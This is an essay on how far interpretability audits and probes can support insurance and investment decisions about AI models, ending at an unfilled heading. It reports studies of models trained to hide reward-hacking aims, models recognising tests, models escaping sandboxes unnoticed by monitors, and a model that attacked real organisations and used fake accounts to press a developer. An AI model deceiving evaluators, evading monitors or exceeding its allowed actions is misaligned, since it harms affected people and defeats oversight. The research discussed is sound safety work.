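A result that every laboratory can repeat may still measure the wrong thing. Researchers often can't wait to see whether a drug prolongs life, so they use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients care about. Cholesterol, for example, can stand in for heart attacks. *Surrogate endpoints and competing risk of death in cardiac arrest research* (McCredie and Scales, 2016) describes the usual sequence, in which early studies measure surrogates and help researchers design larger trials that measure outcomes such as survival.

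The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known warning against relying on a surrogate measure alone. Many patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and these can develop into a fatal rhythm disturbance. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect that the drugs would prevent sudden deaths. CAST began testing this in 1987. Its organisers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo.

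In 1989 the trial's organisers stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. In that part of the trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the organisers continued with a third drug but ended that trial in 1992 because the drug also appeared to do more harm than good.

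The extra heartbeats were a sign of danger, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs also made fatal rhythms more likely in damaged hearts, which the count of extra beats did not show. An intervention on an AI model could fail in the same way. A developer might suppress a feature associated with deception and see the probe's score improve, while the model became no more honest or began to misbehave in some other way.

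Philosophers disagree about the general lesson of CAST. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes it as the standard example of why doctors should trust statistical evidence over mechanistic evidence. But the paper also discusses Holman's objection that drug companies' financial interests badly distorted the evidence, so the case does not show that mechanistic reasoning is inferior in itself. Both readings give investors much the same reason to be cautious about mechanistic evidence, because the company seeking their money usually supplies it.

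To validate a surrogate, researchers need more than a correlation between the measurement and the outcome, since CAST's extra beats had that. They need several randomised trials that measured both, so that they can check whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on patients. For each trial *j*, they fit

$$
\text{effect on outcome}_j = a + b \times \text{effect on surrogate}_j + \text{error}_j
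$$

For a good surrogate, the errors are small and the intercept *a* is close to zero, so a treatment that does not change the surrogate does not change the outcome either. The CAST result would lie far from any line on which fewer extra heartbeats went with fewer deaths.

A biomarker may predict patient outcomes for one type of drug but not another. Statins lower "bad" cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Torcetrapib also lowered it and raised "good" cholesterol, but its maker abandoned the drug in 2006 after more patients died on it than without it. To validate a probe's score as a predictor of harm, researchers would have to change many models by several methods and check whether the models with better scores later did less harm.

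People can also apply a negative result too widely. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that medical guidelines extended CAST's warning to patients with other heart conditions without relevant data. Most of CAST's patients had recently had a heart attack, and few had received the now-common treatments that restore blood flow. An underwriter should also be careful not to reject every probe because one failed on one model.

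### Where the comparison breaks down

Minikel and colleagues could estimate that drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed because thousands of programmes had already succeeded or failed. No one has a similar list of AI models that records what researchers found inside each one and what losses it later caused. Interpretability also has replication problems, but even a perfectly repeatable finding would not come with an estimate of how much it changes the risk of loss.

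Regulation also provides a check on biotech investors' judgment. A company generally can't sell a new drug until it has tested it in controlled trials and a regulator has reviewed the results. Evidence of mechanism therefore helps investors decide which drugs to test, while regulators use the trial results to decide which drugs reach patients. An AI developer can release a model without any equivalent trial. If an insurer covered the model because interpretability research found no problems, it would be using evidence of mechanism in place of a trial. Biotech investors' experience gives insurers little reason to do that.

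An investor in many drugs can be wrong about most of them and still profit, because one success may pay for the rest. Evidence that only improves the average result is therefore very valuable to that investor. But an insurer collects only a premium when things go well, and a single defect shared by many policyholders could cost it far more than the premiums it had collected.

Some AI models can detect that they are being tested, which a molecule can't do. But models are much easier to copy than mice or tumour cells. A second team with white-box access can examine identical weights with the same prompts, and may be able to repeat an experiment in days. If the developer shared the model and the code, the team would avoid many of the problems that stopped Errington and colleagues from completing their experiments.

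The speed of an independent check matters more for AI models than for drugs because models change within months. The molecule that enters phase I is usually the one that patients take a decade later, so evidence about its target remains relevant throughout. IQVIA's *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (2026) reports that drug development times are the longest in the past decade. If a check of a model took as long as Bermingham's, the insurer would probably receive the result after its policyholder had moved to another model.

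## How far interpretability findings can be relied on

Checking a model's internals can take less time than Bermingham's replication did. In an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with a model, and three of them succeeded. This is probably the best-known evidence that auditors can find a hidden defect, but interpretability only partly explains the teams' success.

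### Four teams and one planted defect

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second AI system that scores its answers, and these scores can have odd biases. The researchers made up a list of such biases, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained the language model on documents describing the whole list, then taught it to exploit some of the biases. It began to exploit others it had only read about, which suggested it had learned a general aim of getting high scores. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this aim.

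Four teams tried to find a model's aim without knowing what it was or how the model had acquired it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. Between them, the successful teams studied sparse autoencoder features, tried prompts that might expose the aim, and searched the training data.

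The data made the task easier than usual because it contained the invented documents. If a model acquired a bad aim by accident, its developer would have no documents describing it. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. An underwriter can't treat three successes out of four as a detection rate, because all the teams examined the same model. No team examined a sound model, so the exercise doesn't show how often such an audit raises a false alarm.

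### AuditBench

A later experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used many more models, 56 in all. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in which the researchers had planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method. There was one model for each combination of behaviour and training.

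An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
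| Automated text completion | The model continues many pieces of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | The agent's tool supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads suspicious conversations collected by another AI auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

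The three best tools work without white-box access. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns the answers to the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools did no better than ordinary chat.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from example conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points. This pattern should worry insurers, who most need internal evidence when a model conceals a defect well.

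Interpretability tools helped more in some cases than they did on average. One group of models argued against AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the easiest version, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in eight when it also had sparse autoencoder features, which pointed it towards questions about AI policy. Activation oracles, AI systems that describe another model's activations in words, raised the count to 14 runs, but automated text completion and prefilling reached 15.

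Some of the failures came from the investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Claude Haiku 4.5 is small and old, so a newer agent might well get more from the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that better agents may narrow this gap.

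Other failures were false leads. Models under honesty steering often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating it. The benchmark contains only flawed models, so it cannot measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to wrongly flag a sound one. Most of the researchers were Anthropic staff or fellows, and Anthropic has promoted interpretability as a commercial advantage, so they had little obvious reason to understate how well the white-box tools worked.

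AuditBench still allows a rough estimate of what a clean audit is worth. Suppose that an auditor detects as many defects as the best tool did and never raises a false alarm, which is generous. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

$$
\frac{1-0}{1-0.58} \approx 2.4
$$

An assessor who was 90 per cent sure that a model was sound would become about 96 per cent sure. For the hardest models in the benchmark, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, and the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.3. The assessor would then become 92 per cent sure, and that small gain is hardly worth the cost of the audit.

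Chatting with a model and prompting it are not always better than examining its internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. A model that hides an ability may give no sign of it in any answer, whereas a model that flatters users does so in its answers.

### What internal evidence changed in developers' reports

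Developers already use interpretability when they assess their own models. The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a good early example. The model behaved better than its predecessors in alignment tests, but in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit it remarked that it might be in a test. Anthropic therefore used an interpretability experiment to check whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

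Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations linked to fake or suspicious situations, weakened them, and ran the tests again. In some tests the model misbehaved more often, so recognising the test had probably contributed to its good results. It still behaved no worse than earlier Claude models. Anthropic kept its conclusion that alignment had improved, but with less confidence in the size of the improvement. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this work helped influence the team's change of direction.

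An investor would find this more useful than a statement that researchers had "looked inside" the model, because the experiment addressed a known weakness in other evidence and could have led Anthropic to abandon its conclusion. However, the experiment did not estimate the probability that the model was safe.

Anthropic's later reports combine more kinds of evidence. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It supports this with four claims, which concern Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the training it actually used, and its assessment of the finished models. On any one of these grounds alone, Anthropic calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

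Combining several moderate arguments into a strong one is reasonable if they can fail separately. An underwriter would check this for four fire precautions too, because all four could fail together if they depended on one power supply. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, may be more common than Anthropic believes. Such awareness could weaken both the assessment of the current model and the evidence from Anthropic's experience with earlier ones.

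Anthropic's overall rating changed because of how models behaved. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, some of which affected real organisations. These few incidents therefore counted for more than the favourable evidence about the models' internals. An insurer would probably have reacted in the same way.

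Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, across its automated behavioural audit. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

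On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of how these choices changed the model's behaviour. The objection seems right. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a test, or carry it out because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The 43 per cent would include both cases, although they have opposite implications for an insurer. The older experiment on Sonnet 4.5 at least showed in which direction the behaviour changed.

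The new score did not change the overall rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that misalignment risk remains "low", but complains that such ratings are "ultimately a function of vibes". This criticism is harsh, but an outsider would struggle to tell what internal result would have raised the rating to "moderate".

According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that the reasoning GPT-6 Astra writes out is less useful for monitoring than that of the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is OpenAI's best-known finding about Astra. Axios suggests that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. If so, an assessor could see better test scores and still have reason to trust those scores less. OpenAI found this problem without inspecting activations, but the finding makes such inspection more valuable. Google does not appear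 to have published an internal finding about Gemini 4 that changed its assessment of the model's risk.

### Models that recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, provides some of the clearest outside figures on these problems. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This is higher than Anthropic's 43 per cent partly because the two measure different things, as a model can suspect a test without letting the suspicion affect what it does.

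Evaluation awareness weakens a clean test result by reducing the number of tests that count. Suppose that a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If testers run *n* tests and the model suspects a share *a* of them, the number that reveal how it behaves in ordinary use is only

$$
n_{\text{useful}} = (1-a)\,n
$$

The ElevenLabs certification included 5,835 tests. At a suspicion rate of 96 per cent, about 233 of them would remain. If the model passed all of those, the highest failure rate compatible with the results would rise from about one in 1,950 to one in 78.

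This is a worst case, and the suspicion rate comes from a different model in a different kind of test. It also applies only to failures that the model can avoid by behaving more cautiously. If a voice agent invents a refund policy because it lacks information about the real one, recognising a possible test will not supply that information. Behavioural tests therefore remain a fair basis for pricing mistakes that the model cannot avoid through caution, but not defects that depend on whether it classifies the situation as a test.

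Written reasoning used to help, because testers could read a model's suspicions in it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's findings, describes the institute's tests of what models can now do without writing anything out. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

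UK AISI also tested whether models could escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped the weakest one unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs in that sandbox. The version tested had its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

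*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these figures, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". An insurer that accepted a monitor as a safeguard last year should not assume that the monitor works as well on this year's model.

### When a model mistakes the real world for a test

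The opposite mistake can do more damage. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

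UK AISI then recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

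Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the developer objects that the model knew nobody could get hurt. For an insurer, evaluation awareness is a reason to discount good results much more than bad ones, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can cause a real loss.

The incident also shows how hard it is to tell why a model's behaviour has improved. Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. A buyer choosing between Mythos 5 and a newer model needs to know which, since only improved training gives much reason to expect better behaviour in actual use.

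### Whether looking inside solves the problem

An interpretability tool may help by detecting suspicion that the model does not put into words. Researchers can also sometimes suppress the suspicion and repeat the test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers can record a model's activations only while running it on some input. Suppose a refund agent would cheat customers only in real use, and recognises when it is being tested. It may form no plan to cheat during the test, so a probe for deception would detect nothing, however accurate it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording activations from real customers' conversations, subject to privacy rules. When a probe finds no deception, an insurer should therefore ask which conversations it was run on.

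Suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested can also disturb other parts of the model. Suppose misbehaviour rises from 2 to 10 per cent of runs when researchers turn down a feature for test recognition. If turning down unrelated features by the same amount raises it from 2 to 8 per cent, most of the increase comes from the general disturbance to the model. A report that gives only the first comparison could make evaluation awareness look far more important than it is.

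UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which draws on 25 interviews with experts, concludes that current methods largely work well for today's systems, but that emerging methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the expected decline in oversight. It identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse. Activations could become harder to read too, because reading them depends on models continuing to represent things in ways that people can interpret. The experts disagreed about whether controlled scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence.

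### Features that change when researchers start again

Even when evaluation awareness plays no part, a finding is hard to use if a second team would have found something else. This is a serious problem for sparse autoencoders, whose training starts from random numbers. If the features were already in the model, the starting numbers should have little effect on which features are found.

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model can depend heavily on its random starting point. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data and changed only the starting point. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. They saw the same problem in three language models and two datasets.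 TopK, then the leading design, depended more on the starting point than an older design did.

Suppose an audit report relies on three features, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of reappearing when a second auditor trains a new autoencoder. The chance that all three reappear is less than 3 per cent. The features that auditors care about may be more stable than average, but someone would have to show this for the features in the report.

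An autoencoder can reconstruct the model's activity well even though its list of features depends partly on chance in training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility". An auditor could make the result easier to repeat by keeping the original autoencoder and giving it to the second team, but that team would then be checking the calculations more than the finding.

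### Explanations of models that learned nothing

Repeating an experiment also doesn't help if the method finds meaning where there is none. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on versions with random weights.

They then used a common automatic check, in which an AI system reads passages that activate a feature, writes a description of the feature, and uses that description to predict which other passages will activate it. Features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. This is because a random network still responds differently to different words. A feature may reliably become active on, say, the word "refund", and a description of it can be accurate without revealing anything the model learned.

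The results from random networks cast doubt on the interpretability score in particular. Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then gave it a narrower title. Features from a trained model may still represent more abstract ideas than those from a random one. But a vendor that tells an insurer "95 per cent of our features are interpretable" has not shown that those features explain anything about the model's behaviour.

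*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data for which the researchers knew the true features. The autoencoders accounted for 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 9 per cent of the features. On real language models, the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the feature dictionary stayed random. The fully trained versions scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the partly random ones scored 0.87. This small difference suggests that training does little to find the features the model uses, which is what users hope it does.

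*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had tested thousands of points without allowing for chance. The same thing can happen when someone searches a large model's features. If a developer has 30 million features, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a search for "deception" by accident, the search will return about 3,000 meaningless matches.

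Statisticians know how to correct for this, but the paper argues that interpretability has a more basic difficulty, because a record of a model's activations often fits several explanations equally well. After a loss, competent experts hired by the insurer and the policyholder could give different explanations that both fit the evidence. The paper therefore recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical claim about causes, test it against alternatives, and report its uncertainty.

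### Simple probes and newer methods

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training data. A simple probe on the model's activations did almost perfectly. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar messages, and the team gave fundamental research on these autoencoders lower priority.

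In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the team announced a wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. This helps anyone who wants evidence for a decision, because a method that succeeds or fails at a defined task produces an error rate, which a partial map of a model's concepts does not.

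The disappointing results don't rule out every use of sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose still consider them a useful way to break down a model's activity, as long as the result isn't treated as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. Rakuten's filter worked well with them, and in AuditBench they gave the investigating agent a useful lead about regulation. A lead can be valuable even if another autoencoder would have produced a different one, because the investigator then tests it, and an insurer should give weight to that test.

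Newer methods are designed to avoid labels for individual features. Anthropic has developed natural language autoencoders, which train Claude to turn its own activations into readable text. An auditor could then read a description of what the model was considering instead of guessing from a list of features. But a fluent description is very persuasive even when it is wrong. The activation oracles in AuditBench work similarly. They were among the best white-box tools there, but they beat ordinary chat on only eight of the 14 behaviours.

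Researchers are also trying to predict which features influence a model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. This could save auditors from examining features that have sensible labels but no effect. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting, and an underwriter should do the same.

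Anthropic's team also wants to inspect activations while models are in use and to predict how training will affect alignment, according to Lindsey's December statement of its priorities. Much of the work of establishing detection and false alarm rates remains to be done.

### Which findings a second team could repeat

Probe scores are among the easiest findings to repeat. For the usual simple probe, two teams with the same model weights, examples and settings will get almost exactly the same result, because the standard fitting method has a single best solution. Results may differ with new examples, so the important test is to try the probe on conversations from a different source, which the second team can also do.

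Interventions are also fairly repeatable. If one team reports that turning down a direction in the activations raises the rate of misbehaviour from 2 to 10 per cent, another can make the same change and measure the rate again. The second team can also compare the result with changes to unrelated directions if the first team did not. The teams may still disagree about why the change had this effect, but a buyer often needs to know only whether the effect is real and how large it is.

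Feature labels are much less dependable, especially if the second team has to train its own autoencoder. Circuits built from those features are less dependable for the same reason, although interventions on the original model can confirm individual steps. Claims that a model has no deceptive features are the weakest, because they depend on the autoencoder having found every relevant feature. In Paulo and Belrose's example, 70 per cent of the features did not reappear when only the starting point of training changed.

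### Planted defects and real losses

Even the most repeatable method must be tested on defective models to measure its detection rate. Researchers planted the defects in almost all of the models available, which may make the defects too easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model's internal activity. A defect that emerged gradually during ordinary training could be more spread out. Sheshadri and colleagues also do not know which of their training methods best imitates the defects of future models, and the choice of method greatly affected their results.

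There are also few distinct defects to learn from. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. Suppose a future method found all 14, and that each was an independent test of the method. The lowest detection rate compatible with this perfect record, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, would be

$$
d^{14} = 0.05, \qquad d \approx 0.81
$$

So the method might still miss almost one in five defects of the same general kind. The calculation gives no information about other kinds.

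The planted behaviours also do not correspond closely to insured losses. An invented citation could lead to a claim against a law firm, but excessive enthusiasm in a long conversation probably would not. A method might catch 90 per cent of defects that cost £10,000 each but only 10 per cent of equally common defects that cost £10 million. Its average detection rate would be 50 per cent, yet it would catch only about 10 per cent of the expected loss. Nobody has published a benchmark that weights defects by what they cost in use.

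Real cases are beginning to accumulate, but Anthropic found several of them by reading records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during exercises they were told were simulations. The first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan missed, in which the model also had internet access.

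Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Four incidents from exercises built by a single evaluation partner are far too few to measure how often an interpretability method catches defects in ordinary use. But researchers can still try their methods on these incidents, which nobody planted.

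## What would make a finding auditable

Insurers and investors should want someone outside the developer to check a result before they rely on it. A finding is auditable if an independent person can repeat the work on the same model and reach the same conclusion, using a rule that the researchers fixed in advance. For example, a model might pass if a probe flags no more than 1 per cent of a given set of conversations. Without such a rule, one team could browse a model's features and be reassured while another browsed the same features and was worried, and they would have no way to settle which team was right.

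An auditable finding can still be weak evidence, because two teams can agree on the result of a test that misses most deceptive models.

### What the record has to contain

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors document their work in enough detail for another auditor to verify the results. They also recommend pre-registration, in which researchers write down their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they see any results. For an interpretability finding, the record would need at least the following:

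- **The exact model.** A product name is not enough, because providers sometimes switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded. The record should include a checksum, a short code computed from the weights that changes if any weight changes, along with the agent's instructions and tools.
- **The data.** This means the examples used to fit the method and the separate ones used to test it.
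- **The tool and its settings.** For a probe, these include its weights, the layer it reads and the score at which it raises an alarm. For a sparse autoencoder, the record needs the trained autoencoder itself, since a new one would probably find different features.
- **Every analysis the researchers ran,** including those that failed or gave unwelcome results.
- **The pass mark,** with proof that the researchers set it before they saw the results.
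- **Error rates.** The record should give the detection rate on models with planted defects, the false alarm rate on sound models, and the number of models of each kind.
- **An expiry date,** or a list of the changes that void the result.

It is easy to underestimate how much the full list of analyses matters. Suppose that a probe catches 70 per cent of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. A clean result is then about three times as likely from a sound model as from a deceptive one (0.95/0.30 ≈ 3.2). Now suppose that researchers try five such probes, whose errors are independent, and report only one that came back clean. The chance that a deceptive model passes at least one of the five is

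$$
1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83
$$

and a sound model will almost certainly pass at least one. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2, so the reported result is nearly worthless. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. Researchers who already trust the model may simply assume that the probes that raised alarms were faulty.

The rule also has to deal with close results. If one team's probe flags 0.9 per cent of conversations and another's flags 1.1 per cent, the teams reach opposite conclusions from nearly the same measurement. A larger sample would help, as would treating results near the pass mark as inconclusive. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would show whether a rule works in practice.

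Expiring findings are awkward for insurers because a policy often lasts a year, and a refund agent's supplier might change its model twice in that time. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding, but note that nobody agrees yet on how large a change must be to count. For a probe, some cases are fairly clear. New weights should void the result, because the researchers fitted the probe to the old ones. New instructions alter the model's activations, so someone should at least run the probe again. A higher payment limit enforced by separate software leaves the finding intact, although it makes the agent riskier to insure.

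### What an auditor can do with each kind of access

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can repeat behavioural tests but not probes or interventions. Even behavioural tests may be inconclusive. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR had access through the ordinary programming interface and a little extra information from Anthropic. It could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities without more hard tasks.

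With partial access to internal activity, an auditor can recalculate a probe's scores from activations the developer supplies. This would expose an arithmetic error or a misreported result. But the auditor still has to trust that the activations came from the right model and that the developer did not leave any out. Choosing the conversations at the last minute would make selective reporting harder.

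An auditor with the weights can run the model, record its activations and change them. This is enough to repeat an intervention, compare it with changes to unrelated directions, or train a new sparse autoencoder. Some questions require more access. The successful teams in Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment also had the training data. Brundage and colleagues class training data, source code and internal documents as "outside-the-box" access. In January 2026, they reported that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data or access to model internals.

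Developers have good reasons to be careful with a model's weights, since anyone who copies them can run the model without paying and without the developer's safeguards. Companies negotiating a merger face a similar problem and often use "clean rooms", where a small team examines confidential records under strict controls. An AI auditor could likewise work at the developer's offices or on a monitored computer that the developer provides.

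Supervised remote access could reveal even less. The auditor would send a program to the developer's computers and receive only the scores. If the program ran in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read, the developer would not see the auditor's tests and the auditor would not see the weights. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Cryptographers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs that would let a developer prove that a calculation on secret weights gave a certain result, but these still require too much computing power to be practical at scale.

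Fixing the rule in advance makes it easier for a developer to keep the details of its model secret. To check one probe, an auditor may only need to run a single program and receive a few numbers. An open-ended search for unknown defects could take weeks of new questions, and each answer might reveal more about how the model works. So developers may well agree to outside checks of narrow claims long before they let auditors search freely. But a narrow check can find only the defect that the claim is about.

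### The levels in "Frontier AI Auditing"

The paper appeared in January 2026 with the launch of AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes audits of AI developers. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes the institute as closer to a think tank than an auditor, although it plans some pilot audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in the table are their own very uncertain estimates, and they assumed that significant investment would begin soon when they gave dates for the top two levels.

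| Level | Main access | Time and cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs from several versions of a model, and a few confidential documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internal activity, extensive documents and staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Weights and internal activity of all models, training data, and any process or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
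| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An assurance level such as AAL-2 describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion. An audit could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, so an investor who hears that a developer "passed an AAL-2 audit" should ask what the auditor concluded.

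Interpretability plays a small part at AAL-2, where auditors may use a model's internals to investigate whether it deliberately does badly on tests. At AAL-3 the methods include "comprehensive interpretability research on models", but the paper does not specify which methods auditors should use or how often they should catch a defect. The level mostly reflects the auditors' access and effort, so an underwriter would still need the methods' detection and false alarm rates.

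Brundage and colleagues expect investors and corporate buyers to save money by relying on a shared audit instead of each examining a model themselves. They also think audits could help insurers cover developers and offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. This last use is promising for accumulation risk, because one audit of a popular model could inform decisions about thousands of policies. But a developer's flagship model might pass an audit while many customers use a cheaper version that nobody audited. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company.

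Trout and colleagues similarly advise underwriters to speed up their work by using a customer's existing audit report. The two recommendations are not independent, because Trout and Brundage co-wrote both papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* has another author who also works at AIUC, and The Decoder lists AIUC among AVERI's funders. AIUC would benefit if insurers rewarded audits, but the argument for sharing the cost of an expensive audit holds without AIUC's support.

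### Which audits have followed

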